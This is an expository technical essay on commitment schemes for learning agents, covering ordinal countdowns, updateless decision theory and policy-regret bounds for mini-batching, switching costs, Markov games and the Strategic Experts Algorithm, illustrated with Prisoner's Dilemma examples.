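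The table assumes a rule that Demski did not state, that a successor must fall by exactly one. Without this rule there is no commitment, because an agent at 1,000 that has come to dislike its promise could name 0 and be free after one more round. Even with the rule, the agent must have a choice at a limit ordinal, and 0 is one of the options. Another party can therefore rely on the commitment in the table for only four rounds. Evans and Hamkins do not have this problem, because a player who is losing at chess wants to hold out as long as possible, while a committed agent may want to get out.

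Whether this matters depends on when the choices come. In Kosoy's repeated game the agent chooses before each toss, so it does no harm. But suppose that Omega tosses the coin in January and collects in March, and that the counter reaches ω in February. An agent that knows the coin landed tails will name 0 and keep its $100. Omega will have predicted this, so it would have paid nothing after heads. The agent has to name its limit before it learns whatever the promise was meant to make it ignore. (A rule that the agent must name at least a certain number would also work, if that number covered the collection.)

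Learning theorists have used ordinal countdowns since Freivalds and Smith (1992), in *On the Role of Procrastination for Machine Learning*, though to limit how often a learner may change its mind. Ambainis, Jain and Sharma (1999), in *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification*, describe the ordinal as a measure of how much a learner has to revise its estimate of how many changes it will make. Case and colleagues found that in their setting, where the counter limits a learner's attempts, starting from α+1 instead of α adds no learning power, while moving up to the next limit ordinal does. The extra power comes with longer running times. Countdowns from ω·n lead to running times with up to n stacked exponentials, and some learning problems need that many. These results concern learning functions, with no payoffs or opponents, but they are consistent with the table on which choices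 of ordinal matter.

### What a mistake can cost

Neither Demski nor Kosoy compared the losses under these schemes, but the comparison follows from the definitions. Suppose an agent loses c in every round of a mistaken commitment. If it names n at the start, it loses at most cn. If it starts from ω+k, it loses c(k+1) before it can get out, and c(k+1+n) in total if it then names n. Since n can be any finite number, no maximum loss can be stated at the start. With ω·2+3, the maximum can take longer to become known, because the agent can put off its last choice by any finite number of rounds. With either ordinal, the commitment is still certain to end and the loss to be finite.

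A sensible agent won't name a large number while it is losing money, but the environment may treat it well until it names the number and badly afterwards. For example, Omega might pay out after every heads for nine rounds, wait for the agent to name 1,000, and then stop paying. The agent's conclusion was reasonable given what it had seen, but it loses an average of $50 a round for a thousand rounds.

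Most regret bounds are uniform, meaning that one function of the horizon T covers every environment. If the agent always names n, the cap of cn applies in every environment, and cn/T goes to zero as T grows. If it starts from ω, the mistake is still finite in each environment, so its contribution to regret per round still goes to zero. But an infinite ordinal doesn't by itself give a uniform sublinear bound, because for any T the agent might have named a number larger than T, and its regret at T is then about cT.

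A cap does exist from the start, even if nobody has worked it out, when the agent picks its numbers by a fixed rule, without randomising, based on what it has seen. Each of Omega's rounds has three possible outcomes: tails, heads with a prize, or heads without one. Nine rounds can therefore produce at most 3⁹ = 19,683 different records, and the largest number that the rule assigns to any of them is the cap. The same is true for any starting ordinal, as long as each round has finitely many possible outcomes. The cap may be too large to be useful, though, and whether regret is sublinear depends on how fast the numbers grow and hardly at all on the ordinal.

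A regret theorem would therefore have to be about the naming rule, and nobody seems to have proved one for the ordinal scheme. The schedules with proven bounds use fixed-length blocks or growing phases, and they set those lengths by formula.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* contains a precise version of the same contrast. An opponent has a secret whole number z and keeps asking the learner whether some number x is at most z. The learner can answer yes until it makes its first mistake, at some x. Since z must then be below x, the learner can give whichever answer is correct for most of the remaining candidates. Each further mistake then rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most about log₂ x more. The learner makes finitely many mistakes in every run, but there is no cap on the number until the opponent has asked the question that causes the first one. The paper assigns this problem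 the ordinal ω, and reserves finite ordinals for problems where a fixed cap exists in advance. Unlike the learner, which has no control over the size of x, a committed agent chooses its own number and can keep it small.

### Judging a commitment scheme by regret

Demski wanted to judge a commitment scheme by whether it helps an agent achieve a good regret bound. Demski rejected the alternative of defining regret by the commitments the agent could have made but didn't.

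The hundred rounds against tit-for-tat, where constant defection earned 104, show the problem with the alternative definition. If the agent had no way to commit, its regret is 0, because there is no commitment it failed to make. If it could have promised, once, to cooperate for a single round, doing so in the middle of the game would have earned 0 and then 5 in place of 1 and 1, so the best total was 107 and its regret is 3. If it could have promised to cooperate for all hundred rounds, the best total was 300 and its regret is 196. The agent made the same moves and earned the same payoff in all three cases. This definition compares the agent's payoff only with what the scheme's own commitments could have earned, so a scheme can get a perfect score by offering none.

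Demski fixes the standard first. The defector's policy regret against constant actions is 196 whatever commitments are available, and we can then ask whether ten-round promises, for example, would lower it.

Policy regret can test whether commitments help without being circular, even though its benchmark looks a lot like full commitment. The choice of benchmark does matter. By external regret, the constant cooperator is 200 short, and a device that kept it cooperating would be judged harmful. But the benchmark strategy in policy regret doesn't require a device, since any agent can cooperate a hundred times in a row. Likewise, an agent that always refuses Omega falls $4,950 a round short of one that always pays, whether or not either has promised anything. Promises could therefore have failed to help a learner remove that shortfall.

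The reasoning could still be circular if people called a notion of regret "good" because their favourite scheme did well by it. Demski came close to this elsewhere in the exchange by suggesting that the right definition of regret would allow a learner to one-box. A benchmark needs some independent support, which policy regret has because it measures what the agent would actually have earned by playing differently.

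None of Demski's options passes the test without further detail. Suppose an opponent starts cooperating only after seeing twenty cooperative moves in a row. An agent that tries cooperation for ten rounds at a time, and gives up when it loses, will never discover this. Starting from an infinite ordinal lets the agent extend the trial, but then there is no uniform bound unless something limits the numbers it names.

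### The slow-growing function

Demski doubted that the choice of scheme could be left open, because of an earlier attempt to make agents act as though they had committed in advance. Demski's post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market whose prices improve the longer it runs. To decide problem number n, the agent first looks at the prices after only f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. It uses these rough prices to choose a policy, a program that takes the better prices after n steps and outputs an action. The early prices don't yet reflect certain facts, so the agent chooses its policy as though those facts were still open.

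In counterfactual mugging with a "logical coin", Omega replaces the toss with a calculation, such as a distant binary digit of π. Demski's agent ends up paying as long as the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) steps. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in more cases, because it still doesn't know some easier digits when it chooses its policy, but it also takes longer to perform well.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the prices are nonsense until the market has run for 20 steps. If f(n) is √n, the agent starts choosing sensible policies at problem 400, and if f(n) is log₂ n, it starts at about problem 1,000,000. Suppose also that problem 1,000,000 uses a digit that takes 500 steps to compute. The √n agent has run the market for 1,000 steps, so it already knows that the digit is unfavorable and refuses to pay. The log₂ n agent has run it for only 20 steps and pays.

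Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. Richard Ngo later asked in the comments whether the agent could use the prices after f(f(n)) steps to decide how to use the prices after f(n) steps. This makes the choice more flexible, but the choice then depends on even earlier prices. With f(n) = √n, the agent would rely on prices after about 32 steps at problem 1,000,000, and it would not get its 20 steps until problem 160,000.

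In 2019 Demski saw the same difficulty in commitment schemes. A notion of rationality could acceptably depend on an ordinal if larger ordinals were always better, as in a game of naming the largest number, but going too far with f makes the agent worse off.

The ordinal scheme shares features of the other two. A larger limit ordinal does little harm in itself, since an agent at ω² can go straight to anything that an agent at ω·2 could have named. The harm comes from the finite numbers the agent names on the way down, which can prolong a mistake if they are too large or end a trial before it brings any benefit if they are too small. There is also no largest ordinal to choose. The agent needs a notation for its ordinals, and Case and colleagues point out that no single system of notations that a computer can compare efficiently covers every ordinal that has a notation. Any such system therefore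 has a ceiling, which is again somewhat arbitrary.

Demski returned to the problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory). Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for another $100 every week forever because of that toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid $100 after tails. A strict updateless agent pays every week. Demski expected many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and proposed a condition called Eventual Learning. Under this condition, the agent at time t follows the policy that looks best given what it knew at some earlier time, and that earlier time must keep advancing without limit.

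This has the effect of an expiring commitment without any promise. If the agent learns the result in week 10 and its reference point at week t is week √t, it stops paying in week 100. If the reference point is week log₂ t, it stops in week 1,024. Demski wanted the reference point to move slowly, so that an agent facing a new coin each time would still learn to pay, but the post gives no rule for how slowly. It uses Eventual Learning to show what is wrong with strict updatelessness and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality. It also lists as an open problem whether an ordinary updateless agent could satisfy the condition if it started with suitable beliefs.

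Demski argues that an agent needs broad initial beliefs in order to learn, and that these include a lot of nonsense it shouldn't bind itself to forever. This answers an objection Demski anticipates, that an agent that eventually updates will want to modify itself so that it never does.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports a week of conversations with many updateless decision theorists, who did not agree on how far back an agent's imagined commitments should go. The strongest view is that they should go back as far as possible, even to before the agent existed. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* argues that agents which are "too updateless too early" don't come to dominate.

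### Patience and the length of a commitment

Kosoy preferred to ask what happens as γ approaches 1, instead of holding γ fixed and letting time t go to infinity, because long-run guarantees mean little to an agent that discounts. If an agent mostly cares about the next thousand years, how well it does a million years from now hardly matters to it.

With γ at 0.99, an agent that starts to behave well in round 1,000 has only 0.004 per cent of the total weight left. With γ at 0.9999, it has about 90 per cent. Taking γ towards 1 therefore makes any finite delay negligible. Demski's worry about slow-growing functions remains, but we can measure it by how close to 1 γ has to be. For the √n agent, which needs 400 rounds to become sensible, γ has to be about 0.99975 to leave 90 per cent of the weight. For the log₂ n agent, which needs a million, it has to be about 0.9999999.

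The same approach can help us choose the length of a commitment. If a player loses c each round from a mistake, then the discounted loss over n rounds is c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is a fraction 1 − γⁿ of the loss from a permanent mistake. For any fixed n, this fraction goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

Kosoy was also interested in "semi-anytime" algorithms. The designer gives such an algorithm a lower bound on γ, and its guaranteed performance, usually a regret bound, improves as the lower bound rises. The length of a commitment could also depend on this lower bound. If γ is at least 0.9999, the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at least 10,000 rounds. If it commits for the square root of that, 100 rounds, the loss from a mistaken commitment is at most about 1 per cent of the loss from a permanent one. If γ is at least 0.999999, the same formula gives 1,000 rounds and a loss of at most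 about 0.1 per cent. The square root is only an example, but a length chosen this way is less arbitrary than a bare cutoff because it depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that starts from ω and may name any number has no such guarantee, since for any γ below 1 it could name a number so large that the loss is almost as great as from a permanent commitment.

An "anytime" algorithm would be even better because it needs no information about γ, though its guarantee still depends on γ. Kosoy noted that no such algorithm is possible in some settings, such as delegative reinforcement learning, where the agent can hand a decision to an adviser when acting alone might be dangerous.

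## Holding one action for blocks of fixed length

The simplest commitment scheme with a proven regret bound uses a single block length, τ, which the learner sets before the first round. The learner picks an action, plays it for τ rounds whatever happens, and then picks again. Arora and colleagues analysed this scheme in 2012 under the name mini-batching. It needs no contract or witness because the environment reacts to the learner's actions, not its promises.

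Most papers on this subject count losses between 0 and 1 instead of payoffs, so regret is the learner's total loss minus the benchmark's.

### First mistakes that last for ever

No choice of τ works in every environment. Any learner plays some action y in round 1 with probability p > 0. Suppose the loss is 0 in round 1, and in every later round it is 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then p(T − 1), whatever it does after round 1, while playing any other action throughout would have given zero loss. Its policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which is linear in T. Its external regret is zero, because changing the action in any single later round would not have changed the loss.

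Randomising does not solve this problem. With k actions, the learner must play at least one of them first with probability 1/k or more, and some environment punishes that action. A learner that tosses a coin between two actions has an expected regret of about 500,000 over a million rounds. The learner also cannot work out which first action is safe, because an environment that punishes cooperation for ever looks the same as one that punishes defection for ever until the punishment is triggered. Kosoy set this trap aside as a separate problem.

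*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves the same result for games whose state changes as the players act, with an opponent who remembers the learner's policy from the first episode.

An environment can also make a particular algorithm do badly without punishing any single action forever. EXP3 is a standard learning algorithm that keeps a probability for each action and lowers it when the action does badly. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that runs its own copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently assigns it. The probabilities then even out, so with two actions EXP3 loses about ½ per round. If the learner had stuck to one action, the copy would have kept lowering that action's probability, and the losses would have shrunk.

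Some assumption that mistakes can be undone is therefore necessary. Arora and colleagues assume a memory bound m, under which an old mistake stops mattering once the learner has done something else for m rounds.

The memory bound rules out even some opponents that look back only one round. Suppose an opponent defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. After the learner defects once, the opponent defects, sees its own defection in the next round, and keeps defecting forever. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, reject a sliding window as a model of limited memory because an adversary can use its own actions to remind itself of the distant past. Liu and colleagues make a similar objection to the memory bound in repeated games, where an early deviation can change what the opponents see much later. Tit-for-tat does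 satisfy the bound, with m = 1.

### The algorithm and its bound

Mini-batching wraps a loop around an existing algorithm that already has low external regret.

1. Choose a block length τ greater than m.
2. Ask the base algorithm for an action.
3. Play that action for τ rounds, giving the base algorithm no feedback in the meantime.
4. Report the average loss over the block to the base algorithm, as if it were the loss from one round.
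5. Return to step 2 until fewer than τ rounds remain.

In *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, Feng and Loh (2018) let the base algorithm choose again in each leftover round.

We bound the policy regret by comparing the learner with a fixed action y. Let R(J) be the base algorithm's maximum external regret over J rounds. The base algorithm makes one decision per block, or about T/τ decisions in total, so its external regret measured in block averages is at most R(T/τ). This regret compares each block's average with what it would have been if the algorithm had played y in that block and the earlier blocks had stayed the same. Each block average stands for τ rounds, so this part of the policy regret is at most τR(T/τ).

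That isn't yet the right comparison, because each imagined block of y still follows blocks in which the learner did other things. But the environment remembers only m actions. From round m + 1 of the block onwards, it reacts as it would have if the learner had always played y. Only the first m rounds can differ, by at most 1 each, which adds at most m per block and Tm/τ in all. The leftover rounds at the end number fewer than τ and also cost at most 1 each. The policy regret is therefore at most

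τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret from deciding less often, since the learner makes fewer decisions and the possible loss from each is τ times as large. The second is the regret from switching actions, because the environment may still be reacting to the previous block when a new one starts. The third covers the rounds left over after the last full block.

Many algorithms have external regret of C√J for some constant C. The first term is then C√(Tτ), which grows with τ, while the second shrinks. If τ is of order T^(1/3), both are of order T^(2/3) and the third term is negligible, so a square-root bound on external regret becomes a T^(2/3) bound on policy regret. More generally, external regret of order J^q becomes policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)). For example, J^(2/3) becomes T^(3/4). The new rate is always worse than the original but still sublinear.

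The learner doesn't need to know m, as long as τ turns out to be larger than m. But a learner that knows m can choose τ accordingly and leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. The base algorithm then needs a guarantee only against an oblivious environment, one that ignores the learner's past actions.

### A million rounds with two actions

Suppose the base algorithm is EXP3, there are two actions, T is 1,000,000 and m is 1. EXP3's external regret with k actions is at most √(7Jk ln k), or about 3.1√J when k is 2. The bound then depends on the block length as follows.

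| Block length τ | Deciding seldom | Changing course | Leftover rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,000 | 200,000 | 5 | 207,000 |
| 47 | 21,400 | 21,300 | 47 | 42,700 |
| 74 | 26,800 | 13,500 | 74 | 40,400 |
| 1,000 | 98,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,500 |

With blocks of five rounds, the environment's reaction to the previous block may spoil one round in every five. Lengthening the blocks to 1,000 rounds makes this effect small, but the learner then gets only 1,000 decisions to find the better action.

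The total is smallest where a slightly longer block would add as much to one term as it takes off the other. Lengthening the block by 1 per cent raises the first term by about half a per cent, because that term grows with √τ, and lowers the second by about 1 per cent. These changes cancel when the first term is twice the second, which happens at about 74 rounds. Arora and colleagues' formula, (7k ln k)^(−1/3) T^(1/3), gives 47 rounds, which makes the two terms equal and the total about 6 per cent higher than the minimum. The exact length matters little here, since anything from 41 to 143 rounds comes within 10 per cent of the minimum. Demski's complaint about arbitrary cutoffs has less force when a formula gives the right order of magnitude and a wide range of lengths around it does nearly as well.

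If the learner makes a new choice in every round, τ is 1, which does not exceed m, so the theorem does not apply. Plain EXP3, which chooses this way, does fail. It has sublinear external regret, so by the result of Arora, Dinitz and colleagues its policy regret against tit-for-tat is linear. Arora and colleagues had left open in 2012 whether unmodified EXP3 might do well enough without the blocks, and this result shows that it does not.

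Holding one action for all million rounds gives no regret if the action is the right one and up to 1,000,000 if it is wrong. A learner that picks the action by tossing a coin has an expected regret of up to 500,000. Using blocks of 74 rounds lowers the guaranteed limit to 40,400, even if the learner doesn't know in advance which action is better.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs run from 0 to 5, so one unit of loss is worth 5 points. Against tit-for-tat, the bound of 40,400 guarantees the learner an expected average of at least 2.8 points a round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation and 1 for constant defection. Blocks of three rounds would be long enough for the learner to learn to cooperate with this opponent. After a block of cooperation, cooperating again earns 9 and defecting earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. After a block of defection, cooperating earns 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting earns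 3. The block length that minimises the bound is much longer because the bound has to hold for every environment with m = 1, including those whose losses change over time.

Longer blocks also get cooperation from the opponent who starts cooperating only after twenty cooperative moves in a row. By cooperating throughout a block of 74 rounds, the learner gets nothing for the first 20 rounds and 3 a round for the other 54, a total of 162, while steady defection would have earned 74.

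The guarantee gets worse quickly as memory lengthens, unless the learner uses longer blocks. If m is 10, the bound is about 162,000 with blocks of 74 rounds and about 87,200 with blocks of 345. The guarantee is also weak over short horizons. With T = 1,000 and m = 1, the best block length is about 7 and the bound is about 410, or 0.41 per round, where the largest possible loss in a round is 1. Over a billion rounds, the bound falls to 0.004 per round.

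### When the best plan is to keep changing

The bound compares the learner only with fixed actions, and sometimes every fixed action is bad. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives an example with two actions. An action has a loss of 1 if the learner also played it in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Playing one action for all T rounds gives a total loss of T − 1, while alternating between the two gives 0. A learner that holds its action for blocks of 74 rounds has a loss of at least 73 per block, or about 986,000 over a million rounds, yet it has no policy regret against fixed actions.

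Here, committing to any single action is a mistake, but committing to the plan "alternate" would work perfectly. Arora and colleagues can extend their comparison to sequences that change action up to s times if the base algorithm has a matching guarantee, which adds about sτ to the regret bound. This extension covers occasional changes of action but not a change in every round.

Malik and colleagues use the term complete policy regret for regret that compares the learner with every possible sequence of actions. No learner can keep this regret low in general. Suppose that a coin toss in each round decides which of two actions has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 0. Some sequence of actions has no loss at all, but the learner can only guess, and incurs a loss of 1 in about half the rounds. Malik and colleagues get complete policy regret of about √T in a special case, where the loss from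 an action depends only on how many times the learner has played it in the last m rounds. That dependence must stay the same throughout the game, so the learner can measure it and then plan the best sequence.

### Why T^(2/3) is hard to beat

Arora and colleagues had not proved a lower bound in 2012, so a better method might still have achieved regret of order √T. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) showed that no method can. In their problem, the actions' losses do not depend on what the learner does, but the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes action. It sees only the loss of the action it took, which makes this a bandit problem. The extra loss depends on the current action and the previous one, so the environment has m = 1. For any learner, some sequence of losses forces a regret of at least k^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

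In the construction behind this result, one action is better than the rest by roughly T^(−1/3), but the learner doesn't know which. The losses of all the actions also rise and fall together at random, so when the learner sees a low loss, it can't tell whether it has found the better action or all the losses are low at the moment. It can find out only by switching and comparing the losses before and after. To detect so small a gap, it needs about T^(2/3) switches, each of which adds 1 to its total loss. If it makes far fewer, it probably never finds the better action and loses an extra T^(−1/3) in most of the T rounds, which also adds up to about T^(2/3).

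Dekel and colleagues move the common level by a random walk in which the level in round t is a small random step away from the level in an earlier round, found by changing the last 1 in the binary form of t to 0. Round 180 (10110100) therefore builds on round 176 (10110000). No level is the sum of more than about log₂ T steps, so the walk stays in the range from 0 to 1, and each switch reveals only a little information. If the level were instead drawn afresh in each round, the learner could average it away by holding each action for a long time. An ordinary random walk would prevent that but would soon leave this range.

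The lower bound determines the exponent but gives little information about the actual size of the regret. For two actions and a million rounds, its explicit form, k^(1/3) T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T), is about 6, while the upper bound is 40,400.

The same paper shows that any bandit algorithm whose regret is of order √T, the best possible rate when switching is free, can face losses that make it switch in a constant fraction of the rounds, up to logarithmic factors. EXP3 is one example. Such an algorithm therefore does badly when each switch adds to its loss.

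Better feedback lowers regret when there are switching costs, but not in reactive environments in general. If the learner sees the losses of all the actions after each round, known algorithms keep regret to about √T even when each switch adds to the loss. Feng and Loh proved that regret of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, is again unavoidable if the environment may be any with m = 1. Their proof delays each loss by one round, so that in round t the learner incurs the loss of the action it took in round t − 1, plus 1 if it has switched. Seeing the losses of all the actions in round t then reveals only the switching penalty and the delayed loss of the action taken in round t − 1.

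Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate for the switching-cost problem, up to constant factors. For a fixed number of actions it is (T/log T)^(2/3), slightly better than plain blocks can achieve. Since the learner gets its information by comparing losses on either side of a switch, Gan's algorithm switches between two actions at a random moment inside the block and gives more weight to observations near that moment. It also occasionally tries another action briefly, more often after a high loss. It switches at most four times per block.

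The improvement matters more in theory than in practice so far. For two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, but the bound in Gan's proof has a constant of 310 and comes to about 702,000, much higher than the plain-block bound of 40,400. Gan's result also covers only losses that don't depend on the learner's past actions, plus a penalty for switching. It leaves open whether the same method would help against an opponent who reacts to the learner.

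### Opponents who leave after a fixed time

In some applications, the setting itself determines the blocks. Blocki and colleagues consider a hospital that audits how its staff use patient records. Temporary employees adapt to the audits they have seen, but each leaves after a certain number of audit cycles, and the next one starts with no memory of the earlier audits.

For such cases they define k-adaptive regret, where k is now a number of rounds. The comparison divides the game into windows of k + 1 rounds. At the start of each window, the imagined opponent acts on the actual history of play. Within the window, it reacts to the comparison strategy as the real opponent would have. The measure equals external regret when k is 0, because the imagined opponent never reacts to the comparison strategy, and policy regret when k is infinite.

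Constant defection against tit-for-tat shows the range between the two. Cooperating throughout a window would again earn 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the k rounds after it.

| k | Cooperating, average per round | Defecting | k-adaptive regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Infinite | 3 | 1 | 2 |

(The table leaves out the first window, where the opponent starts by cooperating.) A measure with a small k therefore undercounts what the defector has given up if the opponent stays for the whole game. If each opponent leaves after k + 1 rounds and a new one arrives, k-adaptive regret equals policy regret, so there is no undercount.

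Blocki and colleagues study games in which payoffs also depend on recent outcomes, as when a second privacy violation in a month does the hospital more harm than the first. Learners with sublinear k-adaptive regret exist for every finite k, but not for infinite k. The known method is slow because the number of strategies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of states. They proved that no efficient method exists for k of 1 or more unless NP = RP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. If the players can't see each other's actions, the same is true even when k is 0. Limiting how long each opponent stays makes it possible in principle to control regret, but the computation may still be infeasible.

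### Games with state

In a Markov game, the two players' actions also move the game from one state to another. Play runs in episodes of H steps. For each episode, the learner chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state and step. The learner can then hold a policy for several episodes instead of holding an action for several rounds.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora found that a memory bound is no longer enough. An opponent with no memory can vary its play from episode to episode in ways that take exponentially many episodes to learn. They therefore also require the opponent to be stationary, meaning that it responds to the same recent policies in the same way. Even then, the learner has too many policies to try. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies, and the regret can be of order T until the learner has had time to try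 a substantial fraction of them.

Their last condition is consistency, meaning that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. The learner can then use what it finds out about one policy to learn about others, which makes policy regret of order √T possible. This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound, which relies on losses that drift over time. A stationary opponent keeps responding to each policy in the same way, so evidence from early episodes stays useful.

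*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* reaches the same rate when the learner sees only part of the state. The algorithm keeps every model of the game that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and commits to the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models. In the e-th commitment, it plays the policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes while the opponent adjusts, discards the data from those episodes, and then plays the policy for up to 2ᵉ more. This limit doubles with each commitment instead of staying fixed, so the learner rarely needs a warm-up.

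Long commitments to an optimistic guess are dangerous. In a run of a million episodes, the nineteenth commitment may last 524,288 episodes, more than half the total. The paper proves that with the doubling schedule alone, one badly informed choice can go unchecked for a number of episodes proportional to T. The algorithm therefore tests its model after every episode and ends the commitment early if another model fits the accumulated data much better. In the ordinal scheme, an agent that could quit at any time was not really committed. Here the learner can also quit early, but it sets the exit rule beforehand, and only evidence against the model can trigger it. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on √T regret, even against an opponent who never reacts.

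The method also works when the opponent's memory fades gradually instead of cutting off after m episodes, as long as the warm-up is long enough. If the weight the opponent gives to past episodes shrinks by a tenth each episode, a million-episode run needs a warm-up of about 145 episodes after each change of policy. All these guarantees are in terms of episodes, not computing time. Choosing the optimistic policy means solving a planning problem that is intractable in general even when the learner knows the rules of the game.

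## Following one strategy for longer and longer phases

A learner that uses fixed blocks must choose the block length before the first round, and it loses its guarantee if the opponent's memory is longer than the blocks. In 2003, nine years before Arora and colleagues analysed fixed blocks, de Farias and Megiddo proposed letting the length grow. Their learner follows one expert for a run of rounds, which they call a phase. An expert can be a whole strategy, such as tit-for-tat.

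### The Strategic Experts Algorithm

The learner has r experts. For each expert e, it records Nₑ, the number of phases in which it has followed e, and Mₑ, the average payoff it earned while doing so. Both start at 0. Payoffs lie between 0 and some maximum u. Phase i then goes as follows.

1. With probability 1/i, explore by picking an expert at random, with equal chances for all.
2. Otherwise, exploit by picking the expert with the highest Mₑ, breaking ties at random.
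3. Add 1 to the chosen expert's Nₑ and follow that expert for Nₑ rounds.
4. Calculate the phase's average payoff R̃ and add 2(R̃ − Mₑ)/(Nₑ + 1) to Mₑ.
5. Move on to phase i + 1.

An expert's nth phase lasts n rounds, so its first N phases last N(N + 1)/2 rounds in total. The latest phase makes up N of these rounds, a share of 2/(N + 1). The factor in step 4 therefore keeps Mₑ equal to the plain average over all rounds in which the learner followed e.

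The length of a phase depends on how many times the learner has picked that expert, not on the phase number i. An expert that the learner picks for the third time gets three rounds, even in phase 1,000. The learner cannot end a phase early, however badly the expert is doing.

Unlike many older experts algorithms, this one scores an expert only on rounds when the learner followed it, because only those rounds show how the opponent reacts to that expert.

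### Learning to cooperate with tit-for-tat

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the two experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect". In a phase of n rounds that follows a phase with the other expert, cooperation earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, an average of 3(n − 1)/n. Defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of (n + 4)/n.

| Rounds in the phase | Cooperation | Defection |
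|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.04 |

The Strategic Experts Algorithm ranks the two experts wrongly if its phases are shorter than four rounds. Blocks of three rounds were long enough in the earlier calculation because it compared the two actions after the same previous block. The algorithm instead averages all of an expert's phases, regardless of what came before each one.

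How soon the learner cooperates depends heavily on the first phase, when it always explores because the exploration probability, 1/i, is 1. If the learner picks cooperation in that phase, it earns 3 at once. Switching back from defection later lowers the record of cooperation, but never below 2, while the record of defection falls towards 1 whenever the learner keeps defecting. The learner typically settles on cooperation within a few phases.

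If the first phase picks defection, the learner earns 5, and the record of cooperation is still 0. The learner now cooperates only when it explores. Its first trial of cooperation lasts one round and earns 0. The second normally earns 0 and 3, which brings the average over both trials to 1, just below the record of defection. The third earns 0, 3 and 3, which raises the average over all three to 1.5, usually enough to put cooperation ahead.

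Those three trials can take a long time. The learner explores with probability 1/i and picks cooperation half the time when it explores, so the expected number of trials reaches three only at about phase 616. By then the learner has played about 188,000 rounds, nearly all of them mutual defection. If it explored with probability 1/√i instead, the expected number would reach three at phase 18, after fewer than 150 rounds.

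### What the algorithm guarantees

De Farias and Megiddo proved two theorems about the long run. The first needs no assumptions about the opponent or the experts. If M(s) is the learner's average payoff over the first s rounds, then with probability 1

lim inf M(s) ≥ maxₑ lim inf Mₑ(i),

where the limits are for s and i going to infinity. The lim inf of a record is the lowest level to which it keeps returning. In the long run, the learner therefore earns at least as much per round as its best expert earned in the rounds when the learner followed it.

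An expert whose record stays clearly below the best one gets phases only through exploration, and exploration's share of all phases tends to zero. The proof is harder for an expert whose record repeatedly becomes the best and then falls far below it. Because the record is an average, lowering it by a given amount takes a number of new phases proportional to the number already in it. Once the record is below the leader's, the expert gets new phases only through exploration, so they accumulate very slowly.

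The theorem also implies that if one expert plays the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, the learner's long-run average is at least that payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always defect" guarantees at least 1, so including it among the experts guarantees the learner a long-run average of at least 1.

A guaranteed payoff of 1 is low when cooperation would have earned 3. The first theorem is also easy to satisfy when the learner's early play has lowered what every expert can still earn, as a single defection does against an opponent who never forgives. A comparison with what an expert would have earned from the start requires the opponent to be what de Farias and Megiddo call flexible.

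An opponent is flexible with respect to expert e if there are constants μₑ, c and τ > 0.25 such that

E | (1/s) Σₜ R(aₜ, bₜ) − μₑ | ≤ c/s^τ

for every starting round s₀, every possible history up to s₀ and every number of rounds s. The sum runs over the s rounds after s₀, in which the learner follows e. R(aₜ, bₜ) is the learner's payoff from its own action and the opponent's. Whatever has happened before, then, following e for long enough earns an average close to μₑ.

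Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to both experts in the example. Cooperation averages either 3 or 3 − 3/s, so μ is 3, c is 3 and τ is 1. Defection averages either 1 or 1 + 4/s, so μ is 1, c is 4 and τ is 1.

Many opponents that a computer with limited memory could simulate are flexible too. De Farias and Megiddo consider probabilistic automata, which have finitely many internal states. Each state sets the probabilities of the automaton's actions, and the outcome of the round sets the probabilities of its next state. If the expert and the opponent are both such automata, their pair of states is a Markov chain, which means it changes at random according to fixed probabilities. The opponent is flexible if this chain has a single recurrent class, meaning that it ends up moving among the same pairs of states wherever it starts.

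Whether an opponent is flexible depends on the expert as well as the opponent. If both play tit-for-tat, they can cooperate forever, defect forever, or take turns exploiting each other, with average payoffs of 3, 1 and 2.5. Which pattern they follow depends on the history, so the chain has three recurrent classes and the condition fails. If the opponent makes a random mistake in a small fraction of rounds, the players drift between the three patterns and the average settles at 2.25 from any start, so the opponent is flexible. The rarer the mistakes, the longer the average takes to settle.

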